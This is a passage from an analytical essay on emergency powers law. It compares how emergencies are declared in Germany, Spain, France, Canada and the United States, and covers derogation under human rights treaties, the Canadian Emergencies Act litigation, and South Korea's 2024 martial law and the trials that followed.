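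Legislatures could do much of what Busk wants by ordinary statute, if a majority supported it. A ruler who governs without that majority may not share Busk's aims, as Trump's energy emergency shows. Busk himself warns of a "fossil fascism", but he does not explain how to make sure the right people take charge. Climate change will last for generations, so a state of exception that continued until the danger passed would have no foreseeable end.

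### Trigger wording and the power to declare

The legal step from threat to declared emergency depends on the conditions the law requires and on who may make the declaration. Countries combine these rules differently, and Spain's constitution contains more than one combination.

| Regime | What must exist | Who declares |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, state of defence | An armed attack on the country, or an imminent threat of one | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority in the lower house |
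| Spain, state of siege | An insurrection or use of force against the state or constitution | An absolute majority of the lower house, on the government's proposal |
| Spain, state of alarm | A danger on a list that includes natural disasters, epidemics and shortages of basic goods | The cabinet, for 15 days, after which the lower house must agree |
| France, state of emergency | Imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or a public calamity | The cabinet, for 12 days, after which parliament must agree |
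| United States, national emergency | No definition | The president |

A closed list of events, like the one for Spain's state of alarm, is the easiest wording to check, because it only requires establishing whether a listed event, such as an epidemic, is happening. But it doesn't cover dangers the drafters didn't foresee.

A broad legal definition of an emergency can cover threats that nobody foresaw, but governments can also stretch it. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lets states suspend some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Britain relied on this provision after the attacks of September 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. When the detainees' challenge reached the House of Lords in 2004, eight of the nine judges were unwilling to reject the government's claim that such an emergency existed. Lord Hoffmann disagreed,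 saying that terrorists could kill and destroy but that this did not threaten the life of the nation.

If the law contains no definition, the declarer's own judgement is practically the whole test.

### Germany and the United States

West Germany's parliament added the state of defence to the constitution in 1968, despite large protests by students and trade unionists, many of whom feared a new Article 48. The government can apply for the declaration but cannot make it. The Bundestag, the lower house, must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent. If the Bundestag cannot meet in time, a committee of 48 members of the two houses, none of whom may be federal ministers, decides, also by a two-thirds vote.

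The constitution also covers an attack so sudden that nobody can vote, by treating the state of defence as having begun when the attack did. Once it is in force, command of the army passes from the defence minister to the chancellor, and the federal parliament can legislate on matters that normally belong to the states. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during this time, which rules out a dissolution like Hindenburg's in 1930.

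Germany has never declared a state of defence. Its legal definition is so narrow that it did not cover COVID-19, so the federal and state governments restricted daily life under an ordinary infection control statute. A strict trigger makes the gravest powers harder to invoke, but it may also encourage governments to act under laws with weaker safeguards.

In the United States, the president declares a national emergency by signing a proclamation. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires him to name the statutes he intends to use, but it does not define an emergency. In February 2019, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared an emergency to use military construction funds. He told reporters that he "didn't need to do this" and simply wanted to build faster. If the law had required urgent necessity, this admission might have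 invalidated the declaration. Opponents who sued had to rely mainly on the spending laws because Congress had given judges no definition of an emergency to apply.

### Why the declarer should not hold the powers

Trump's declaration shows why many designers of emergency laws want one body to declare the emergency and another to use the powers, as in the Roman dictatorship. A government that gains power by declaring an emergency has a motive to declare one regardless of the danger. Even a government with no plans for dictatorship may want emergency powers, because they are often quicker and more convenient than bargaining with a legislature. If another body has to agree, the government must justify the declaration to people who gain less from it.

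In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls a majority, so requiring a simple majority vote may do little to check it. Germany's two-thirds rule is meant to ensure that part of the opposition also agrees, but it lets a hostile minority block a necessary declaration. In the Reichstag elected in July 1932, a two-thirds rule would have given the Nazis and Communists a veto over the republic's defence.

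Voting also takes time, and legislators depend on the government for most of their information. France and Canada therefore let the cabinet declare first and seek approval within days. By the time parliament votes, the powers are already in use and a refusal would embarrass the government, so refusal is less likely. Canada added another check by giving the courts a definite test to apply.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

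Under Canada's War Measures Act of 1914, a cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that war, invasion or insurrection existed, which left judges almost nothing to review. Pierre Trudeau's government used the act in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police then detained nearly 500 people.

Canada's Parliament replaced the War Measures Act with the Emergencies Act in 1988. As the Federal Court of Appeal recounts in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the original bill let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Legislators changed the bill to require that the cabinet believe this "on reasonable grounds". The responsible minister, Perrin Beatty, told them that the change would allow people to challenge a declaration in court.

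The act provides for several types of emergency. For a public order emergency, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

1. There is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part of that definition covers activities that support or threaten serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.
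2. The threat amounts to a national emergency. In the version that mattered in 2022, this means an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceeds a province's capacity or authority to deal with it.
3. No other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively.

The government must also consult the affected provinces, ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and hold an inquiry afterwards.

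No government used Canada's Emergencies Act in its first 34 years. In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a new vaccination requirement for truckers crossing the US border. They blocked the city centre for about three weeks. Other protesters blockaded border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, the country's busiest crossing. Ottawa's police chief said on 2 February that there might not be "a policing solution". On 14 February, police at the Coutts crossing in Alberta arrested eleven people and seized 14 firearms. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invoked the act the same day.

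The new regulations banned assemblies likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade, and let officials compel tow-truck operators to help. Banks had to freeze the accounts of people who took part in the banned protests, and they froze about 257 accounts. Police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and cleared the streets. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on 21 February, and the government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

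### The inquiry and the courts

Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold, though he did not find the factual basis overwhelming. He cited problems with policing and with coordination between governments, according to the Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. He also thought words such as "threat" and "serious" left room for reasonable disagreement.

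In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion, and in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. The appeal judges accepted that ministers have wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the legal conditions exist. But a court can use the evidence ministers had at the time to test whether those conditions were met.

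The judges held that "serious violence" against people means at least bodily harm, and that purely economic losses do not count as violence against property. They reasoned that otherwise a government could declare an emergency over any protest that blocked a pipeline or a railway. The only clear threat of serious violence was at Coutts, and the police had largely dealt with it before the declaration. The police in Ottawa were short of officers, a problem new laws would not fix.

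The record of the government's own advice was awkward for it:

- The director of CSIS had reported that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada as the law defined it, although he eventually agreed with the decision to invoke the act.
- The head of the police force responsible for federal law, the RCMP, wrote that the police had "not yet exhausted all available tools". She had been unable to present this view to the ministers' crisis group the day before.
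- The final memorandum to the prime minister promised a more detailed threat assessment, which nobody ever wrote. It argued that the situation met the definition but conceded that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

Both courts also found breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the regulations criminalized protest even by people who were not breaching the peace, and the order on bank accounts allowed searches without a warrant.

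The government argued that it did not have to wait for violence or for another report while blockades spread, police were overwhelmed and provinces were asking for help. It accused the courts of judging with hindsight. Mosley had lent this argument some support by writing that he might have agreed with the ministers had he taken part in their discussions. The appeal judges replied that a judge can make mistakes in a crisis too, and that Mosley's sympathy for the ministers did not make their decision reasonable.

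The complaint about hindsight has some merit where the courts relied on how peacefully the blockades ended, but much less when applied to the missing threat assessment, because ministers could have known on 14 February that they did not have it.

The government applied on 17 March 2026 to appeal to the Supreme Court. Ottawa needed tools to protect public order and national security, a spokesperson said in CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). Government lawyers say the lower courts' reasoning "neuters" the act, according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October to hear the case, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The government has until 1 February 2027 to file its main argument, according to the Supreme Court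 of Canada's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), which showed no hearing date at the end of October 2026.

The rulings so far are unusual. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, observes that common law courts have normally deferred to executives that declare emergencies, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls Canada a notable exception to a drift towards rule by decree. But the first ruling came almost two years after a nine-day emergency, so if the Supreme Court agrees with it, the main effect will be on the next government that wants to use the act. That government could ask Parliament for a looser definition, and Rouleau has already recommended separating the act from the CSIS definition.

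### Declaring without cause and declaring too late

A government can declare an emergency without good cause or declare one too late. Stricter conditions for declaring an emergency make the first error less likely and the second more likely, but better evidence can reduce both.

Needless declarations are hard to identify even afterwards. If the feared disaster never arrives, the government can say its measures prevented it, and critics can say the disaster was never coming. Canada's government told the Court of Appeal that its measures had brought the crisis under control, but the judges pointed to border crossings that police had reopened without those measures. The Ottawa protest lost momentum after banks froze accounts, but nobody can know what ordinary policing with more officers would have achieved.

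A late declaration leaves visible damage, though people may blame the disaster rather than the delay. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry estimated in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure depends on a model of how the virus would have spread. Courts seldom examine late declarations. A protester whose bank account was frozen under an emergency declaration can challenge it, but someone harmed by the lack of a declaration usually has no decision to challenge and no law that required the government to declare one. Judicial review therefore mainly deters needless declarations, and pressure to declare in time has to come from politics.

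Secret evidence weakens both kinds of check. When the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans in 1944, government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army's claims of disloyalty and spying. Researchers found the documents decades later, and in 1983 a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying the removal order. In the Canadian case, the government had blacked out the minutes that might have shown why ministers ruled out using the army. The Court of Appeal held that the gap counted against the government, because the cabinet had to show that its decision was reasonable. The ruling gives ministers a reason to disclose what they can, but it could also lead a court to strike down a justified declaration because ministers withheld their best evidence to protect an informant.

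Technical evidence can be hard to check even when it is public. Legislators cannot easily tell a sound epidemic model from a bad one, and the experts who could advise them may work for the government or have built the model themselves. Ministers have the same difficulty, so they may trust a bad model or reject a sound one in good faith.

Late declarations are especially hard to catch when the evidence is secret and technical, because people do not know to demand a declaration. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating nearby Pripyat, whose residents could not see or feel the radiation. The rest of the world learned of the accident on the third day, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive dust on their shoes.

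## What may be suspended and what may not

A government that declares an emergency under its own law must still obey the human rights treaties it has joined. Two of the main treaties allow derogation, a formal, temporary release from some of a state's obligations. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, applies to more than 170 states. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies to the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Both articles set conditions for derogating and list rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency.

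Lawyers use two documents to interpret Article 4. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets it. A group of lawyers drafted the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation* in Siracusa, Sicily, in 1984. Neither document is binding, but courts and governments often cite them.

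### Ordinary limits come first

Governments often do not need to derogate, because most rights have limits even in normal times. Under the European Convention, a state may restrict public meetings if a law permits it and the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as protecting health. A ban on large crowds during an epidemic can meet that standard. Derogation is for measures that no ordinary limit would permit, such as imprisoning people without trial because ministers think they are dangerous.

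When someone complains about an emergency measure, the European Court of Human Rights first asks whether the Convention's ordinary rules permit the measure. It examines the derogation only if they do not, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). During COVID-19, nearly every European government restricted movement and meetings, but only ten derogated from the Convention.

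### The conditions for derogating

Suspension requires a war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The Strasbourg court has defined such an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, but it has accepted crises centred on one region, such as Northern Ireland or south-eastern Turkey. Under the Covenant, even an armed conflict qualifies only if it threatens the life of the nation.

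The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially and to follow its own constitution when it does, which makes it harder to suspend rights without public notice. Article 15 does not mention a proclamation, but it forbids measures that conflict with a state's other international obligations, which usually include the Covenant. In 1993 the Strasbourg court accepted a British home secretary's statement to Parliament as a sufficient proclamation.

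Every measure must then be strictly necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee applies this to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. Even in a real emergency, it expects a separate justification for each measure. Under the Siracusa Principles, a measure is not strictly necessary if ordinary limits on rights would have dealt with the threat. The committee thinks limits on movement and assembly are generally enough after a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident.

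Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, derogating measures may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. That list omits nationality and political opinion. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights has no such clause, but a separate article of the Convention bans discrimination, including on those two grounds.

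Finally, the Covenant requires the state to tell the other parties immediately, through the UN secretary-general, which provisions it has suspended and why, and to notify them again when the derogation ends. States have often neglected this, and the committee has sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while examining a country's routine report.

### Rights that no emergency can suspend

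| Right | Covenant | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Protected | Protected, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman or degrading treatment | Protected | Protected |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Protected | Protected |
| Freedom from punishment under retroactive criminal laws | Protected | Protected |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Protected | No separate right |
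| Freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract | Protected | States may derogate |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Protected | States may derogate |

Liberty, privacy, movement, assembly and expression are on neither list, so a government can suspend them if it meets the other conditions. The right to a fair trial is also missing, but the Human Rights Committee holds that governments must preserve its core. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, the accused must be presumed innocent, and a detainee must be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful. The committee also rules out hostage-taking and collective punishment.

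Northern Ireland shows how the two kinds of right differ in practice. In 1971 the authorities there began interning suspected members of the Irish Republican Army without trial. They also interrogated fourteen men using hooding, loud noise, forced standing, and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that Britain's derogation covered the internment, but that the interrogation methods were inhuman and degrading, which no derogation could excuse.

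A crisis can still affect how judges apply an absolute right. Rytter (2025), in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, describes a complaint by migrants whom Italy had held in poor, overcrowded conditions on Lampedusa in 2011. The Strasbourg court said that the sudden influx of migrants could not justify inhuman treatment. But it considered the influx when deciding whether the treatment was inhuman, and concluded that the treatment was not.

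### Lawless and the Greek colonels

Ireland detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected IRA member, without trial for five months in 1957, when the IRA was raiding Northern Ireland from the Irish Republic. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights found that his detention would ordinarily have violated the right to liberty, but it unanimously accepted Ireland's emergency derogation from that right. Critics argued that the sporadic raids damaged relations with Britain but hardly threatened Ireland's own institutions.

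In April 1967 army colonels seized power in Greece. They derogated from the Convention, claiming that the communists had been about to take over. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they could reach the court. In 1969 the Commission concluded that no communist takeover had been imminent and the derogation was therefore invalid. It said that an emergency must be actual or imminent, and so exceptional that the restrictions the Convention allows in normal times are clearly inadequate.

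After the finding, Greece left the Council of Europe before the other members could suspend it, and the colonels stayed in power until 1974. But the case established that a government cannot prove an emergency merely by declaring one. It also explains why lawyers are wary of relaxing the imminence requirement, since the colonels had justified their coup by predicting a disaster.

### The Belmarsh detainees

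Britain detained its foreign terrorism suspects after September 2001 because it could not lawfully deport them to countries where they risked torture. Parliament let the home secretary hold them indefinitely, and the government derogated from the right to liberty. Many of the suspects were held at Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London. No other European state derogated over the threat from al-Qaeda.

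In 2004, the House of Lords let the government's claim of an emergency stand but ruled against the detention of foreign suspects by eight votes to one. British citizens suspected of the same activities remained free. The foreign suspects could also leave prison if they agreed to go to another country that would take them, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. Most of the judges concluded that the policy discriminated by nationality and that the emergency did not strictly require it. Lord Scott added that the government should at least have to show why monitoring or restrictions on movement would not have been enough.

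The ruling did not free anyone, because British judges can declare an act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews and electronic tags and applied to citizens as well. Control orders were less severe than prison, but they show that an argument from discrimination is weak, because a government can answer it by extending the restriction to everyone. Rytter sees signs that the Lords would have rejected indefinite detention even if it had covered British suspects.

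In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The attack supported both the government's view that the threat was real and the judges' view that it did not come only from foreigners, since three of the bombers were born in Britain. The Strasbourg court agreed with the Lords on both points in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009).

### How much discretion governments have

The Strasbourg court gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning room to make their own judgement. It reasons that national authorities are in direct contact with events and know more about them than an international judge. In the Belmarsh case Lord Bingham made a similar argument about national courts. Ministers had to predict what people around the world might do, and he thought it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety.

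Rytter argues that judges should defer to governments more on whether an emergency exists than on the measures taken, more on facts than on proportionality or discrimination, and more on substance than on procedure. He finds that European courts roughly follow this pattern. They therefore defer less than Posner and Vermeule recommend.

Rytter counts only one case in which the Strasbourg court itself rejected a government's claim of an emergency. In that case, Armenia had declared an emergency in 2008 after violence at protests over a presidential election, and had censored the press. The court ruled in 2021 that the protests had not threatened the life of the nation. The court has much more often rejected measures taken under an emergency. For example, it ruled against Turkey for holding a detainee for 14 days without outside contact, and for dismissing a public employee after the 2016 coup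 attempt without access to a fair trial.

The threat to the life of the nation is therefore a weak test in practice, and strict necessity is the main limit on governments. That may be sensible, since judges can assess a detention more easily than a terrorist threat. But the Armenian ruling took thirteen years, so a government that only needs to silence its opponents until a crisis passes has little to fear from the Strasbourg court.

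### The American approach

The US Constitution has no general derogation clause, although it allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts. American judges therefore ask whether a president had legal authority to act and whether the action violated a constitutional right. They have no separate test for a threat to the life of the nation.

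The leading case on authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately and described three situations:

1. When a president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress, his power is at its greatest.
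2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he and Congress may share authority, and the outcome is uncertain.
3. When he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its lowest, and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had rejected a proposal to allow seizures. His scheme works well for disputes between president and Congress, but does little to protect a minority that both want to harm. Congress had backed the wartime removal of Japanese Americans by making it a crime to disobey the army's orders. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court said that restrictions based on race required the most rigid scrutiny, but upheld the removal largely on the army's word. Jackson was one of three dissenters.

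Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving internee $20,000. The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where Chief Justice John Roberts called it gravely wrong from the day it was decided. The same ruling upheld President Trump's ban on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Roberts said that limiting the entry of foreigners was very different from forcibly relocating citizens because of their race. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying that the court was again accepting a claim of national security without examining it properly.

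The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a U.S. president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three on 20 February that the act does not authorise tariffs.

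The majority reasoned that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. No president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years. Roberts and two other justices added that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power this large, even in an emergency statute. Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three justices in the majority thought the act's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case.

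The court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies, a question the government had argued no court could review. The ruling therefore limits what a president gains by declaring an economic emergency, but leaves him largely free to declare one. In his dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Trump could impose most of the tariffs under other laws. Many of those laws require an investigation first, or limit the size or duration of the tariffs. The court also left open whether importers would get back the tariffs they had paid, which were estimated in 2025 at more than $200 billion (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*).

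### Imminence and distant catastrophes

An event that could kill everyone would threaten the life of a nation, so existential risks are serious enough for derogation. But the Strasbourg court and the Siracusa Principles also require the emergency to be actual or imminent, and many existential risks are uncertain and may be decades away. The best opportunity to prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, might come years before anyone could call it imminent.

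In *A and Others v United Kingdom*, the Strasbourg court loosened the imminence requirement somewhat, holding that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain when the government derogated, but an attack could have come at any time without warning. The court also judges a derogation mainly by the facts known at the time, so a government does not lose its case merely because the danger never materialised.

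But if "imminent" means that something could happen any day, nuclear war has been imminent for decades, and a government could derogate for as long as nuclear weapons exist. European case law does not clearly prevent this. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide that it has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted for many years that there was one in Northern Ireland. The Human Rights Committee, by contrast, insists that derogations be temporary.

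Another approach is to call a danger imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Some international lawyers use this test to decide when a state may defend itself against an attack that has not yet begun. It suits a slow-building catastrophe much better than a test based on how soon the disaster will happen. But it would rely on forecasts, which judges are least willing to second-guess, and the Greek colonels also claimed to have acted just in time. A court would at least need evidence that the chance was about to pass and that less drastic measures would fail.

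The treaties also set no minimum probability for a threat. A 1 per cent chance of extinction within a year would be a graver danger than a riot that is certain to happen, but judges have no settled method for comparing the two. But the imminence requirement applies only to measures that need a derogation, and many measures against catastrophic risks do not need one.

### Closing the laboratories

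Suppose hospitals in a European city report dozens of cases of an unknown lung disease, and genetic tests suggest that someone engineered the virus causing it. Investigators suspect the virus leaked from a laboratory but do not know which one. The government orders all of the country's high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous microbes, to close for 60 days.

The closure mainly affects the owners' right to property, and arguably the researchers' freedom of expression, which can protect academic work. States can limit both rights even in ordinary times. The European Convention lets them control the use of property in the general interest, and stopping an epidemic clearly qualifies. The government could probably close the laboratories without derogating from the Convention.

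Quarantining exposed staff would restrict their liberty more severely, but the Convention expressly permits detention to prevent the spread of infectious diseases. In a 2005 case about a Swedish man with HIV, the Strasbourg court held that such detention must be a last resort. The government would need a derogation to hold scientists for weeks without charge while it looked for the culprit. Even with one, it could not torture them for information or test an experimental vaccine on them without their consent, since the Covenant's ban on torture also covers medical experiments.

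The right to life also requires governments to act against known dangers. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts warned the authorities of the risk. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life. A government that ignored good evidence of a leak could face a similar claim, so courts have at least some means of dealing with a response that comes too late.

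If a laboratory owner challenged the closure, a court would first ask which law authorised it and what officials knew when they ordered it. The court would probably accept their assessment of the virus if the evidence was reasonable, but it would look more closely at why they closed every laboratory. Closing them all may be the only way to be sure of stopping another leak while nobody knows the source. But some laboratories would be needed to study the virus and test treatments, so an order with no exemptions could lead to deaths and would be hard to defend as necessary.

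The court would also ask whether the government had treated similar risks alike. In 2022 a Strasbourg chamber ruled by four votes to three against a Swiss ban on demonstrations during the pandemic, partly because people could still gather indoors at work. The court's Grand Chamber later dismissed the case because the trade union that brought it had not first used the Swiss courts, so the ruling is not a binding precedent. Even so, a government that closed private laboratories but let its own continue identical work would have to explain the difference.

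An American president could close federal laboratories as their manager, but would need a statute to close private ones. He might rely on a public health law that allows regulations to prevent the spread of disease. The Supreme Court refused in 2021 to read that law as permitting a nationwide ban on evictions, but closing a possible source of infection is much closer to the measures the law mentions, such as disinfecting buildings and destroying contaminated articles. A president relying on that law could claim to be in Jackson's first category, though a court might still reject a closure that covered laboratories with no plausible link to the virus.

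Now suppose there has been no leak, but scientists warn that one could cause a global catastrophe within twenty years. The danger is not imminent, so a European government could not derogate. Its parliament could still close the most dangerous laboratories by ordinary law, because limits on property do not require an emergency. The owners could argue that stricter safety rules would be enough, and a permanent closure would be harder to justify than a 60-day one, especially without compensation.

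The 60-day order could also become unlawful before it expired. If inspectors traced the virus to one laboratory on day 20 and found the others safe, the government would have to let the others reopen or find a new reason to keep them closed.

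## How emergencies end, and why some do not

An emergency order with a fixed term, such as one that closes laboratories for 60 days, expires without anyone having to act. Many other emergency measures continue until someone ends them, and the people who could do so may benefit from the measures or have stopped noticing them. In December 1950 a British policeman stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, and demanded the identity card that a wartime law of 1939 required him to carry. The law was to lapse when the government declared the emergency over. The war had ended five years earlier, but no government had made the declaration, so the judges held that the law still applied and that Willcock had broken it.

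### Who has to act

| How the emergency ends | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Nobody | It ends on the set date |
| Renewal by vote | The legislature, to keep it going | It ends when the current term runs out |
| Termination by the legislature | A majority of members, and in some countries the president too | It continues |
| Court ruling | Someone who can sue, then the judges | It continues |
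| Executive decision | The government that holds the powers | It continues |

A sunset clause makes a power or declaration expire on a set date unless someone renews it, which puts the burden on those who want the emergency to continue. Most modern ones allow renewal, because a danger can outlast any date legislators pick.

Renewal votes check emergency powers only if the legislature might refuse. Gross (2020), in *Emergency's Challenges*, calls sunset clauses and renewal requirements "mere bumps on the otherwise smooth road" to permanent emergency rule. El Salvador's legislature approved a 30-day state of exception in March 2022, after a surge of gang killings. President Nayib Bukele's party controls the legislature, which had extended the measure more than forty times by the end of 2025. Former CIA officer Edward Bogan points out in The Recursive's *Why Emergency Powers Are Democracy's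 Stress Test* that efforts to remove presidential term limits went ahead during the same period.

Courts seldom end an emergency, because a lawsuit usually takes longer than the crisis. Governments often give up their emergency powers voluntarily, as Canada's did after nine days in 2022. But where the law relies on the executive alone to end an emergency, a government can keep those powers if it prefers to.

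### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution sets no time limit on martial law. According to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, the president must notify the National Assembly when he declares it and must lift it if a majority of the members ask him to. In December 2024, liberal opponents of President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, controlled the Assembly.

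Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law in an unannounced television address. He called the Assembly a "den of criminals" and promised to eradicate "anti-state forces", according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. By 10:50 police were blocking the way into parliament, according to an Assembly official cited by BusinessWorld. At about 11:30 the military command issued a decree that banned political activity, put the media under its control and allowed arrests without a warrant. The main opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed his journey to the Assembly, asked citizens to come and help, and filmed himself climbing the fence.

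Special forces landed by helicopter around midnight. About 1,500 soldiers were deployed that night in all, according to defence ministry figures in Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. Parliamentary aides piled office furniture against the doors, but at about 12:30 a.m. some soldiers broke windows and climbed in, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possibility of Elite Personnel from Subangsa Special Task Force*. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later told lawmakers that Yoon had told him by phone to break down the door and drag out the members inside. Kwak said he did not carry out the order.

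The speaker, Woo Won-shik, reached the chamber at 12:35 a.m. and opened the session at 12:47. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to lift martial law, including 18 from Yoon's party. The soldiers began to withdraw soon afterwards, but martial law formally remained in force until the cabinet lifted it at 4:30 a.m.

### Yoon's removal and trials

The first impeachment vote failed because most of Yoon's party boycotted it. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him, which suspended his powers. The vote was 204 to 85, with the votes in favour just above the required two-thirds of all members. He stayed in the presidential residence, protected by his guards, until investigators detained him on 15 January 2025.

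The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April. The judges acknowledged that the opposition had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials during his presidency, and said the opposition should have sought compromise. But they found no actual crisis on 3 December that could justify martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Yoon could have vetoed bills or gone to court. He had also told ministers of his decision without letting them discuss it, and had failed to notify the Assembly promptly.

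Yoon argued that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong), a South Korean judge highlights the court's answer that martial law cannot legally be used as a warning. It requires an actual crisis that the police cannot handle, and a president may not declare it merely because he expects one. Won (2025) notes in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that Korean courts had condemned earlier abuses of emergency powers only after the country became a democracy.

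By early December 2026, courts had also ruled in four criminal cases against Yoon:

- A district court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, report the presiding judge's view that Yoon had intended to paralyse the Assembly for a significant time. Yoon has appealed. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).
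- In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. This was the first of his sentences to become final, as the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports.
- On 4 December an appeal court reduced a 30-year sentence to 23 years in a case about drones sent over North Korea. The judges found that Yoon had approved the flights to create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers say the drones were a response to balloons that North Korea had sent south carrying rubbish.
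- In November the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, his first final acquittal, as The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports.

Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was sentenced to 30 years in prison for his part in the insurrection. In November the Supreme Court voted nine to three to overturn the conviction of the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, for aiding the scheme, because prosecutors had not proved that he intended to help, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. The case returned to the appeal court.

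These sentences should deter a future president from declaring martial law without cause, but they may also give a president who has already done so a stronger reason to stay in power.

### The rule, the soldiers and the snow

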